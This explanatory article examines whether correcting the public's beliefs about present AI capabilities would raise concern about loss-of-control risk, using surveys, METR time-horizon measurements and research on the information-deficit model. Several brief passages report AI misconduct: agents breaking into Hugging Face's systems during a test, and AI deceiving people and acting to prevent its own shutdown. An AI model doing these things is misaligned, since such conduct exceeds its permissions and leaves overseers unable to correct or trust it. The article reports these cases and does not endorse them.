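# Public awareness of current AI capabilities and concern about future AI risks

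## The argument and the steps it depends on

Public awareness of AI capabilities, meaning what people outside the field believe existing AI systems can do, is disputed mainly because of one argument. Some people who work on AI risk think the public worries too little about future AI, largely because it doesn't understand what present AI can do. A person who thinks a chatbot is a slightly better search engine is unlikely to believe that its successors could escape human control. If this misunderstanding is the obstacle, accurate knowledge of today's systems should raise concern about later ones. Critics answer that many people already worry, that some overestimate what AI can do, and that the people with power over AI can understand its abilities and still carry on as before.

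The *awareness gap* is the difference between what people believe AI systems can do now and what tests and use show they can do. People may overestimate or underestimate these abilities. A *frontier system* is one of the most capable AI models available or in testing at a given time. A *present capability* is something an existing system has done, rather than something forecast. *Loss-of-control risk* is the risk that capable AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can stop or correct them.

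### The four steps

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column of 10 September 2026 compares a mid-career manager with a data scientist at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The manager uses AI for searches and better emails and does not understand the hype. The data scientist watches models improve all day and finds some of what they do unnerving. Both are invented types, so the comparison provides no data. The column adds that AI companies work with new models weeks before release and see early training results from later ones months ahead, an advantage the manager could not overcome by being more curious.

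At its strongest, the argument goes like this. Most people cannot judge a forecast about machines that do not exist, but they can judge a machine that does. A good deal of the quarrel over future AI is really a quarrel over present AI, and anyone can check the facts in that one. Whoever sets out to inform the public therefore needs no speculative premise and no frightening story, just a fair showing of what the systems do. Nor does everybody have to be ignorant, or persuadable. Four things have to be true of enough people:

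1. They underestimate what AI can do now.
2. Evidence changes what they believe.
3. The new belief raises their concern about future risks.
4. Their concern changes what decision makers do (legislators, officials, regulators and company heads).

The argument depends on every step, and any one of them can fail even if the others are true. People might underestimate AI but dismiss the evidence of what it can do. They might accept the evidence but conclude only that AI is a better tool than they had thought. Or they might worry a great deal but have no effect on anyone in power.

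In *Behind the Curtain*, a later column in the Axios series, VandeHei and Allen (2026) come close to asserting the whole chain. They call AI risk a present problem and want leaders to discuss "the good, bad and ugly of AI" with the public nearly every day. But they also report that people hate AI and mostly don't expect it to improve their lives. Better explanation is supposed to help with that too, and it's not clear that the same explanations can make people both more alarmed about AI and more positive about it.

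The argument predates the systems it now refers to. In 2023 a user of the forum LessWrong posted *Capabilities Denial*, an essay that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had written to the user's instructions. The essay used the term for claiming that AI systems are much less powerful than they are, and applied it even to specialists in AI bias, who worry about AI but place the danger in its weaknesses. It recommended treating such people like deniers of climate change, by exposing their cherry-picking, addressing their underlying fears, and stressing the consensus of experts. But that consensus was that AI has the *potential* to be extremely powerful, which is a forecast that someone can reject without denying any present capability.

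One commenter thought the suggestions had little substance and were aimed at public relations. The human poster replied that capabilities denial was basically a public-relations problem. The commenter answered, more convincingly, that people need an accurate idea of "what can ai do now, and what might it be able to do soon?"

Another early forum post, *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, predicted that new scares would help to shift opinion. It gave the example of Russ Roberts, host of the podcast EconTalk, who had been highly skeptical but seemed mostly won over after an interview in which the writer Erik Hoel argued calmly about the risk of extinction. If Hoel's argument persuaded him, Roberts reached step 3 without the first two, which suggests that learning about present AI is at most one way people become concerned. The author admitted that they had not done a systematic review.

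### From present capability to future risk

People's views of what AI can do now should affect their views of what it might do in ten years, partly because a forecast needs a starting point and a rate of change. People who get the starting point wrong will tend to get the rest wrong. A company survey offers some evidence of this. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The two groups also differ in their experience of present AI. Among US adults who use it at work, 26% say that it cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less, against 59% of the staff. This evidence is weak, because people who join an AI company probably expected a lot from AI before they arrived. Their expectations also can't be used to judge whether the public's are correct.

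The other reason is credibility. A warning about machines that outwit their makers sounds like a film plot, and many listeners dismiss it for that reason. An existing system that does part of what the warning describes removes that excuse, although it proves nothing about the rest. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei complains that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable, and that by 2025–2026 the opportunities of AI, and no longer its risks, were driving many political decisions. Amodei runs Anthropic and has a stake in which warnings count as sensible. Still, if he is even roughly right, the earlier warnings lacked evidence about real systems.

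Neither reason is enough to lead someone to fear losing control of AI. Losing control requires a system that can resist correction and acts against its makers' intentions. News that a model writes good software is evidence about the first condition but not the second. People can also accept every test result without extrapolating from it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a future in which AI is far more advanced than today, but rejects "fast takeoff", the idea that AI could improve so abruptly that society has no time to respond.

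A forum post, *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI*, argues that how people feel about today's chatbots may be a poor guide to how they will feel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The author's ideal was a generation of clumsy AI agents, programs that act on their own, that would be too error-prone to take over anything but would do expensive damage in public. The author thought the agents' behavior would change minds where test scores had not. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, which came rather close to what the author wanted, and Axios described Washington as rattled.

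### AI systems in late 2026

Much of the discussion of AI progress goes back to one chart. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, plots each model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A blog post, *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, describes METR's method. METR gave people software tasks and paid them extra for speed or success. People failed a task if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or took more than eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people succeeded in one hour and four hours, the length is two hours. METR then gave the same tasks, with no time limit, to twelve language models released between 2019 and 2025.

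The next step is to fit a curve to each model's successes and failures. In the usual form, the chance of success on a task is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time that people need, h is the model's horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If b were 1, the model would succeed at 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and at a third of tasks twice as long. So a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours, and it certainly doesn't mean that a manager can hand over any two-hour job. At that length the model fails half the time, and on tasks picked because someone can score them.

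GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes and OpenAI's o3 reached nearly two hours. Over the whole series, the horizon doubled roughly every seven months. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. The two rates most likely differ because recent models have improved faster than the series as a whole.

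On 20 November 2026, METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially while judgment lags behind. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is partly because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, works best where a computer can check the answer. The result is *uneven capability*, in which one system is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

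Progress may also be speeding up, though outsiders can't see most of the evidence. METR spent from 12 August to 29 October inside Anthropic with access to internal data, and reported on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, an estimate that is also very uncertain. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgment more than METR would like.

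Two critics give reasons to read the chart with care. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both tenfold gains look the same on the chart. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) compares the chart's extrapolations with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds far shorter horizons in real work. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict. Naam still calls the capabilities impressive, but argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut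 tasks, and METR's own results on judgment lend him some support.

The chart also allows a rough estimate of how wrong an out-of-date belief is. A year-old picture of AI is off by a factor of eight if the doubling time is four months, and by a bit more than three if it is seven months. If someone with that picture knows the growth rate and extrapolates from it, their forecast for any later milestone will be only a year late. Someone unaware of the trend will be wrong by much more. For step 3, then, two impressive demonstrations a year apart are probably more useful than one.

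### Four things that concern can mean

Concern is how worried a person says they are about AI, and it means little unless we know which risk they have in mind. Concern is already high by some measures. Futurism's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology* cites an Economist/YouGov poll in which 70% of Americans thought AI was "moving too fast". Figures like that count against the argument if it claims only that the public isn't worried enough.

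People can be very concerned about AI but hardly concerned about loss of control. Political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, and found them much more worried about present risks from AI, such as discrimination and misinformation, than about future catastrophes. In an interview published by Robert Wiblin, the speaker says the public's big worries are that people's abilities and relationships will decay. The speaker shares these worries up to a point, but says someone who works on AI risk would not rank them first. Defenders of the four-step argument therefore need to specify that they mean concern about loss of control.

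Priority is how high a person ranks AI among public issues. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement saying that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* looks at people who rejected it. Many objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, but the analysis suggests they might still support action against AI risk. A survey that asks only for a ranking would count these people as unconcerned.

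The remaining question is whether the public is willing to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that prominent figures' warnings have increased interest in regulation, despite the coverage they have received since the launch of ChatGPT. The paper attributes this to people reacting badly to talk of existential risk. Yet Americans do mobilise over AI. Axios reported that by September 2026 much of the backlash had formed around lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. Some opponents of data centres surely believe that the machines inside them are useless. This partly supports step 4, because it shows that the public can put pressure on politicians, and partly weakens it, because the public has done so without first learning what frontier systems can do.

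### The information-deficit model

People in other fields have long believed that facts will persuade the public. The *information-deficit model* is the view that public attitudes to a technology differ from those of experts mainly because the public lacks facts. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) describes how surveys from the 1980s on seemed to confirm this view by showing that people knew little textbook science. On this view, resistance to nuclear energy or genetic science came from ignorance, superstition and fear, and would shrink as people learned more.

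Allum and colleagues pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries to test the link between knowledge of science and attitudes to it. Each survey had a quiz, with items such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves, and questions about attitudes to science. With age, sex and education held constant, a quiz score one standard deviation higher went with an attitude more favourable to science by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, a real but very small effect. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, later found a positive correlation in all but one of 144 countries.

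The effect behind this average varied considerably by topic. It was 0.14 for attitudes to science in general, about zero for genetically modified food, and slightly negative for environmental science. When the quiz was about biology and genetics, there was a small positive link between knowledge and attitudes to modified food, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to teach people about AI in particular. But in this literature knowledge goes with *approval*. The AI argument shares the deficit model's assumption that learning the facts changes people's attitudes, but expects them to become more worried, which nothing in these surveys shows.

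Climate change is the closer parallel, because there too the experts are more alarmed than the public. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, and tested their knowledge of basic science and their skill with numbers. People with higher scores were very slightly less worried (the correlations were −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy). They should have been more worried if ignorance explained low concern.

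Values made a far larger difference. People with an egalitarian and communitarian outlook gave climate risk an average of 7.4, while those who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom gave it 3.15. As knowledge and numeracy increased, concern rose slightly in the first group and fell in the second, so the best-informed people were the furthest apart. Kahan and colleagues suggest that it makes sense for individuals to share their group's view, because disagreeing can lose them friends while their private opinion has no effect on the climate. They also suggest that people who are good at reasoning are good at explaining away information their group dislikes.

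The study was observational, and its quiz on electrons and antibiotics did not test knowledge of the climate or of what AI models can do. Its warning applies to AI only to the extent that AI has become a marker of political identity. Amodei thought it clear by 2023–2024 that this would happen. But in September 2026 Axios quoted senators as far apart as Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz expressing alarm about AI, and VandeHei and Allen call the loathing of data centres the most bipartisan topic in America. For now, people may therefore judge facts about AI more fairly than they judged facts about the climate.

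### A worked example

Even under seemingly generous assumptions, better information might make only a small share of people more concerned about future AI risks. In an example with invented numbers, 40% of 10,000 adults underestimate AI. Good evidence corrects half of those 4,000, and a quarter of the 2,000 who change their minds become more concerned about future risks. That is 500 people, or 5% of the population, and the other 95% are as concerned as before.

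Now suppose that another 30% overestimate AI. The same evidence reaches them, half of the 3,000 accept it, and a quarter of those 1,500 become less concerned, having learned that the systems are weaker than they thought. That takes away 375 people, or 3.75 points, and leaves a net gain of 1.25. With u for the share who underestimate, o for the share who overestimate, c for the share of each group that evidence corrects, and r for the share of those whose concern then changes, the net gain is

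c × r × (u − o) = 0.5 × 0.25 × (0.40 − 0.30) = 0.0125

If the two groups respond alike, whether the campaign raises or lowers concern overall depends on whether u is larger than o, and better teaching can't change that. But the groups may well respond differently. If half of the corrected overestimators lost concern, instead of a quarter, the loss would be 7.5 points and the public would be less worried on balance than before. A campaigner could try to get the full 5-point gain by reaching only the underestimators, but this would leave the overestimators' mistakes uncorrected.

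## What people believe AI can do now

Nobody has good real-world values for u and o, the shares of the public who underestimate and overestimate AI. To measure them, a pollster would need a reliable list of what AI can and can't do, and would have to ask people about each item. Most pollsters ask vaguer questions, such as whether AI is clever or useful. Their polls still show what people have in mind when they hear "AI", and a few come close to testing whether people know what it can do.

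### What people picture

Americans most often associate AI with chatbots. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February, the first in which Pew asked which technology comes to mind when people think of AI. About three in ten people named chatbots in general or a particular brand. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*, 7% mentioned images and videos, 6% generative AI or large language models (the technology inside chatbots), and 3% search engines. Pew listed every kind of answer that at least 3% of people gave, and AI agents were not among them. Agents, which carry out long jobs on their own, are much closer than chatbots to what worries people who fear losing control of AI.

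So when a pollster asks about "AI", many people are probably answering about a chatbot, and often one they don't use, since 51% in the same survey said they do not use chatbots at all. Nearly everyone (96%) had heard at least a little about AI, and 48% had heard a lot, up from 26% in 2022. People who have heard a lot about AI may still have a completely wrong idea of it.

From 16 to 20 July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens whether AI currently thinks better or worse than the average person. Of those asked, 33% said better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. The margin of error was 4 points, so the difference between the first two figures is too small to show which view is more common.

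The answers barely changed when YouGov made the comparison harder. Americans put AI ahead of the average college professor by one point and the average computer programmer by two. Its lead over the average toddler was 45 points, which means that more than a quarter of people did not say that AI thinks better than a toddler. Many of them probably don't believe that a machine thinks at all, whatever it can do. 52% said that AI thinks better than Donald Trump. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say so, which suggests that the answers reflected opinions of Trump more than beliefs about AI.

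When YouGov asked about questions that need factual knowledge, 44% said AI is better than people and 18% said it is worse. For complex reasoning, 33% said better and 28% worse, and for creativity, 25% said better and 37% worse. This is roughly what one would expect from people who think of AI as a very good search engine, like the manager in the Axios column. People who use AI a lot were more likely to rate it above humans in each area.

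How useful people find AI is a weaker guide to what they believe it can do. Fox News polled 1,004 registered voters from 28 February to 2 March 2026, and 53% said AI will change the way we live "a lot" in the next few years, while another 34% said "some". But 53% also found it not very useful or not at all useful in their daily lives, and only 12% found it very useful. Voters seem to consider AI a thing of the future, but they might also be judging their own needs accurately. Among voters aged 65 and over, 67% found little or no use for AI, and a retired person who never writes software, for example, doesn't need a system that writes it well.

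People have more chances to see AI replace human work when they are at work themselves. In July 2026, Epoch AI (2026) and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed US adults whether AI now does all or nearly all of any task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. One in five said yes for at least one of ten tasks, most often analyzing data. Beliefs about whole jobs again differ between the present and the future. Rasmussen Reports' *Just 23% Think Artificial Intelligence Could Do Their Job* also found that 64% think AI will probably do most American jobs in 25 years. These beliefs are consistent, so they don't show an awareness gap either.

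### Now, later or never

Arguments for informing the public often include the claim that people treat things AI already does as things it might do one day. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, reports a direct test of this claim, an online survey of 2,000 US adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. For each of 16 abilities, respondents said whether AI has it today, will have it in one of three future periods (the last starting ten years out) or will never have it. They could also answer that they were not sure.

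Many people recognized that AI can recommend films and translate correctly. Many also recognized that it cannot feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. Fewer people were right about two abilities that bear directly on loss-of-control risk. Just under half were right about whether AI can deceive humans, and even fewer about whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown.

This is the best available evidence for step 1 of the argument, and it is strongest on the points that matter most to the argument. But people can get an item like deception wrong by choosing a later date, "never" or "not sure", and only those who choose a later date are treating a present capability as a future one. Those who answer "never" disagree more fundamentally, and those who answer "not sure" may just be admitting that they don't know.

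Bryson Gillette grouped people by total score: 24% scored high (12 to 16 right), 61% moderate (8 to 11) and 15% low. A moderate score doesn't require much knowledge. If any answer except "already can" counts as right for the things AI can't do, someone guessing at random between "can" and "can't" will average 8 out of 16 and usually land in or near the moderate range. The total also doesn't distinguish underestimating AI from overestimating it, since a person can lose a point either by denying that AI deceives people or by believing it has emotions.

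The sponsor is the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group whose interests are clear from the title of its announcement, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). A sponsor can't easily make people unaware of deception by AI, but it can choose to ask about deception and leave out the abilities that people find reassuring.

To examine the same claim another way, YouGov (2025) asked 1,122 US adult citizens how AI compares with professionals at ten tasks now, and how they expected it to compare in a decade. The survey ran from 8 to 11 August 2025. The table combines "much better" with "somewhat better", and "much worse" with "somewhat worse".

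| Task | AI better now | About equal now | AI worse now | AI better in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 23% | 22% | 57% |
| Creating software | 29% | 24% | 27% | 44% |
| Conducting scientific research | 24% | 20% | 39% | 34% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20% | 21% | 43% | 32% |
| Creating visual art | 20% | 24% | 42% | 28% |
| Driving cars | 16% | 15% | 54% | 23% |
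| Conducting therapy | 11% | 14% | 58% | 16% |

The last column is higher than the first by 15 points for software and by only 5 for therapy. These gaps should be far larger if people mostly thought AI's abilities were still to come. If everyone who rates AI above professionals today expects it to stay there, about two thirds of those who expect AI to be better at software in 2035 already thought it was better in 2025. The larger group of doubters, which includes the 20% who expect AI and professionals to be equally good, doesn't expect AI to be better even in ten years, so if they are wrong, their mistake is about more than timing.

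These ten-year expectations had also hardly changed. In June 2023, YouGov put the same question to 2,000 adults, each of whom rated half of a list of 30 tasks. Between then and 2025, the share who expected AI to be better than professionals went from 55% to 57% for translation and from 43% to 44% for software, and stayed at 16% for therapy. Over those 26 months, a time horizon that doubles every seven months would have grown about thirteenfold, and "a decade from now" had moved from 2033 to 2035. People with high expectations in 2023 had no need to revise them, but hardly anyone else seems to have adopted them.

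### Forecasts against measurements

Beliefs about METR's time horizons, unlike most beliefs about AI, can eventually be checked against a measurement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records at prediction. For one question, answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, they predicted the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours.

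The public's median forecast for the horizon in December was 3 hours, compared with 3.4 hours for the experts and 3.5 for the superforecasters. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's forecast, and it meant the horizon had covered more than four fifths of the rise that the median expert expected for the rest of the year.

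The public's forecast of 3 hours was close to the experts' 3.4, and both look too cautious, so the results don't show an ignorant public and well-informed experts. The expert forecast implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months, which is METR's long-run rate and slower than the recent one. Anyone who knew that the record was 1.5 hours could get to 3 by guessing that it would double, so the public's answer is weak evidence of what people knew beforehand.

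The groups disagreed much more about when a model would have an 80% horizon of eight hours. The superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' was 2030 and the public's was 2037. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes

log₂(8/3) ≈ 1.4 doublings

which at one doubling every seven months would take about ten months. The public's two medians together imply that after 2026 the horizon will double only about once every seven years. The experts' imply about once every three years. Each pair of medians may come from different people, and progress may well slow down. But a slowdown that severe and that sudden needs some explanation, and the likelier one is that many people did not think of progress as repeated doubling. Critics of the chart such as Naam and Fithian don't help them much here, because the question was only what METR's benchmark will show, whatever that is worth in real work.

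Experts have also revised their views on broader questions. The institute asked people to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale invented by the forecaster Nate Silver, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The public's average rose least, from 7.18 to 7.25.

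In March 2026, a slight majority of adults surveyed for the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said AI was developing faster than they had expected. People who underestimated the pace of AI development can still overestimate what AI can do now.

### People who think AI can do more than it can

Some people believe that human-level artificial general intelligence already exists. Dupont, Wride and colleagues (2023), in *What does the public think about AI?*, polled 2,052 US adults from 8 to 19 March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The report gives the share who held this belief inconsistently, as 28% in its summary and 21% in the main text. Asked which animal comes closest in intelligence to the most advanced AI, 29% chose an adult human and 10% a dog.

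The public expected AGI sooner than the experts did, the reverse of the pattern with time horizons. Dupont and colleagues' median respondent expected AGI in the 2030s, according to the main text, while the expert survey they cite had a median of 2059. Some of this gap must come from what people take "human-level" to mean. 47% said that an AI would be as smart as a human if it could hold a conversation with one, a standard ChatGPT very nearly met. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires an AI to beat the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Its experts gave a median of 2050 for that, assuming it happens this century. A person who says AGI is here and an expert who says it is 24 years away may therefore agree about what current chatbots can do.

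Mistakes about how chatbots work are harder to attribute to differing definitions. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026), a professor's blog post, analyzes the data they released. Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. But 45% thought that a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought that a human in the background writes each reply. Only 28% chose the answer that the survey counted as correct, that a chatbot guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned.

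Mishra worries that people who think chatbots take their answers from a database of verified facts will trust them too much. This seems right, because those people would have no reason to check the answers, but the survey didn't test it. Only 51% knew that "hallucination" means that an AI makes things up. Chatbot users were no more likely to know this than non-users (49% against 52%), and regular users were about as likely as everyone else to think the answers come from a database.

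Believing that AI is a database can also make people underestimate it. A database cannot write a program that nobody has written before, or find a new way into a company's network. The same person can trust a chatbot's answer about a medicine too much and dismiss a report about an AI agent that broke into a computer system. Mishra's example of a sound understanding also needs a small correction, because many chatbots now search the web before they answer, and a person who has watched one do so can reasonably think that it looks things up.

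Many US adults don't trust AI much to provide accurate information. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens about this from 31 March to 2 April, 47% said they trusted it a great deal or a fair amount, and 45% said not much or not at all. Whether either group is mistaken depends on the question they have in mind and the system they would use.

People seem fairly good at recognizing AI failures they can see. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) asked 960 people in the United States to imagine using a fictional chatbot called Waso. The 24 scenarios were drawn from reported incidents and covered 12 kinds of failure. In one, Waso suggested recipes for a friend with a nut allergy. Eight experts had checked which failure each scenario showed. Participants were widely aware of failures that appear in a chatbot's output, such as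 hallucination, but often unaware of those that come from its developers' earlier decisions, such as which data to collect and how to use it.

Half the public doesn't know what hallucination is, yet Li and colleagues' participants recognized it well. Searchlight tested whether people knew the term, whereas Li and colleagues described the event. Plenty of people must have caught a chatbot making something up without knowing the word for it. Li and colleagues also recruited through Prolific, a website where people take studies for pay, whose users are likely to be more comfortable with software than average.

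People can also overestimate AI by inferring too much from a single good answer. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) describes a method for studying this, in which researchers show people how a language model answered one question and ask how well they expect it to do on another. People may reasonably expect a model that can do college physics to be able to do elementary mathematics too. That inference is safe for a human student, but often not for a system with uneven abilities. People can just as easily underestimate AI when they see a chatbot fail at a silly puzzle and conclude that it can't do anything hard.

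AI researchers were complaining about exaggerated claims before most of the public had heard of AI. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter chaired by Brooks for a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, says that AI has gone through cycles of excessive hype for 70 years. It says that the present cycle is the first most people have lived through, and that they lack the means to judge the claims they hear. As an example, it describes how social scientists studied what to do for drivers who would lose their jobs to self-driving trucks, but the trucks did not arrive when expected.

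The panel also asked researchers whether the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality, and 79% of those who answered disagreed. This result shows what researchers think the public believes, and the chapter does not test the public. As the chapter points out, only 36% of the people who took the survey chose to answer this part, and those who care about hype were probably the most likely to answer. The statement also didn't specify the direction of the error, so a researcher who thinks the public badly underestimates AI would have had to disagree too. Brooks is surely right that most of them meant hype, given that 78% wanted a community effort to counter it by checking claims about AI.

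### The problem with answer keys

The correct answers to a test of AI knowledge can go out of date very quickly. In 2021 (13 to 15 July, according to GeekWire), the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute in Seattle, and the polling firm Echelon Insights gave 1,547 US adults a quiz of 20 statements to mark "true", "false" or "don't know". Only 16% passed, and Ai2 concluded in *America needs AI literacy now* that most Americans are "AI illiterate".

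*U.S. Adults Fail AI 101*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that 79% of people responded incorrectly to the statement that AI can write basic software programs by itself, for which the right answer was "false". Sixty-four percent wrongly believed that AI could transcribe a conversation as well as an adult. Ai2 was unhappy that 70% thought of AI as a single program that can do a broad range of tasks, such as completing sentences and controlling robots, when in fact AI programs could perform "only narrow, well-specified tasks".

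The software question would be marked differently now. By January 2023, the date on Ai2's page, ChatGPT was already writing short programs for anyone who asked, and the view that one system can do many different things had become much closer to the truth than the opposite view. A person who has believed since 2021 that AI can write software was overestimating it then but is correct today, even if they have learned nothing about AI since. Many of the 79% who failed may have been responding to films rather than evidence, but they still ended up with a more accurate picture than the people who passed.

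Even at the time, the quiz's answers were debatable. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, was unsure whether it was true that AI can read chest X-rays as well as a radiologist. He had worked on a system that did about as well as humans in research, but systems that succeed in the lab often do worse outside it. He was inclined to answer "don't know", which would have earned no credit.

Ng's difficulty was with the word "can", which doesn't specify a success rate. In the formula for time horizons given earlier, with b set to 1, a model that completes 80% of tasks lasting 3 hours and 6 minutes has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and will complete about 61% of tasks lasting eight hours. Someone could use that last figure to defend either a yes or a no when asked whether the model can do a day's work. The word also doesn't specify which system is meant. The best model in testing, the best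 one on sale and the free one on a phone may be a year or more apart, so a person who accurately describes the free one will seem to underestimate AI to anyone who has the test results.

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research on public opinion and found several general problems. AI is a "varied and shifting concept", results depend heavily on the wording of questions and on the sample, and findings soon become outdated. There are also too few good studies that ask the same questions repeatedly, although the review's database held about 1,800 questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023.

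Polls on whether people can recognize AI's work show how question wording can affect results. Fox News found that 60% of voters were confident they could tell if something was AI-generated. When YouGov asked in August 2025 how often people could tell human-written text from AI-written text, only 33% said always or usually, and 34% said sometimes. The public seems overconfident in the first poll but fairly realistic in the second.

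People's descriptions of their own AI knowledge are a poor guide to how they score on a test. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 45% of high scorers said they had only a basic understanding of AI, and 35% claimed a working knowledge. Among low scorers, the figures were 35% and 24%. High scorers rated their knowledge somewhat higher, but a researcher who used self-description to identify well-informed people would mostly pick the wrong ones.

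Some survey answers that suggest ignorance of AI may be weak evidence of it. In 2023, Dupont and colleagues asked people which things AI could already do at a human level, and just 38% picked writing computer programs. Only 54% picked playing chess, though a computer had beaten the world champion in the 1990s. About half of those who took the Ai2 quiz also knew about chess. If nearly half of people missed such a famous event, perhaps because they were hurrying through a list, then the 38% for programming does little to show that they had missed the news of 2022. A careful survey would include something like chess to find out how many correct answers to expect on even the easiest item.

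### How large the gap is and which way it goes

The same poll can suggest that the public underestimates or overestimates AI, depending on how capable the reader thinks AI is. For example, YouGov asked in August 2025 how AI compares with professionals at creating software. Of those asked, 9% said AI was much better, 20% somewhat better, 24% about equal, 12% somewhat worse and 15% much worse, while 20% were not sure. The table shows how many people underestimated or overestimated AI under three different assumptions about the right answer.

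| If AI was really... | Underestimate (u) | Correct | Overestimate (o) | u − o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat better than professionals | 51% | 20% | 9% | +42 |
| About equal to them | 27% | 24% | 29% | −2 |
| Somewhat worse than them | 15% | 12% | 53% | −38 |

The earlier worked example used invented rates, in which half of people accept a correction and a quarter of those change how concerned they are. At those rates, an information campaign would raise the share of concerned people by about 5 points under the first view, lower it by almost as much under the third, and leave it unchanged under the middle view.

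In August 2025, the third view was probably closest to the truth for whole software projects, which is evidence against the idea that the public always lags. The best models then failed half the time at tasks that take a professional a few hours, though on short, well-defined jobs a model could be just as good as a professional and much faster. By late 2026, models could complete tasks several times longer at the same success rate, so the first and second views have become easier to defend. If the public's answers have stayed the same, as its ten-year expectations did between 2023 and 2025, many people have since begun to underestimate AI.

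A single figure for the awareness gap would be misleading, because people underestimate AI in some respects and overestimate it in others. They underestimate what AI does on its own, and more than half failed to recognize that it can deceive or resist being shut down. They also seem to expect later progress to be much slower than it has been. But they overestimate how reliable chatbots are and how much their inner workings resemble a person or an encyclopedia. Judging by the Searchlight survey, roughly half the public makes at least one of these mistakes about reliability, which is about the same as the share that underestimates AI's ability to deceive. Step 1 of the argument, that the public thinks AI is weaker than it is, is therefore true of many people for the abilities that matter most for loss of control, but it doesn't hold as a general statement.

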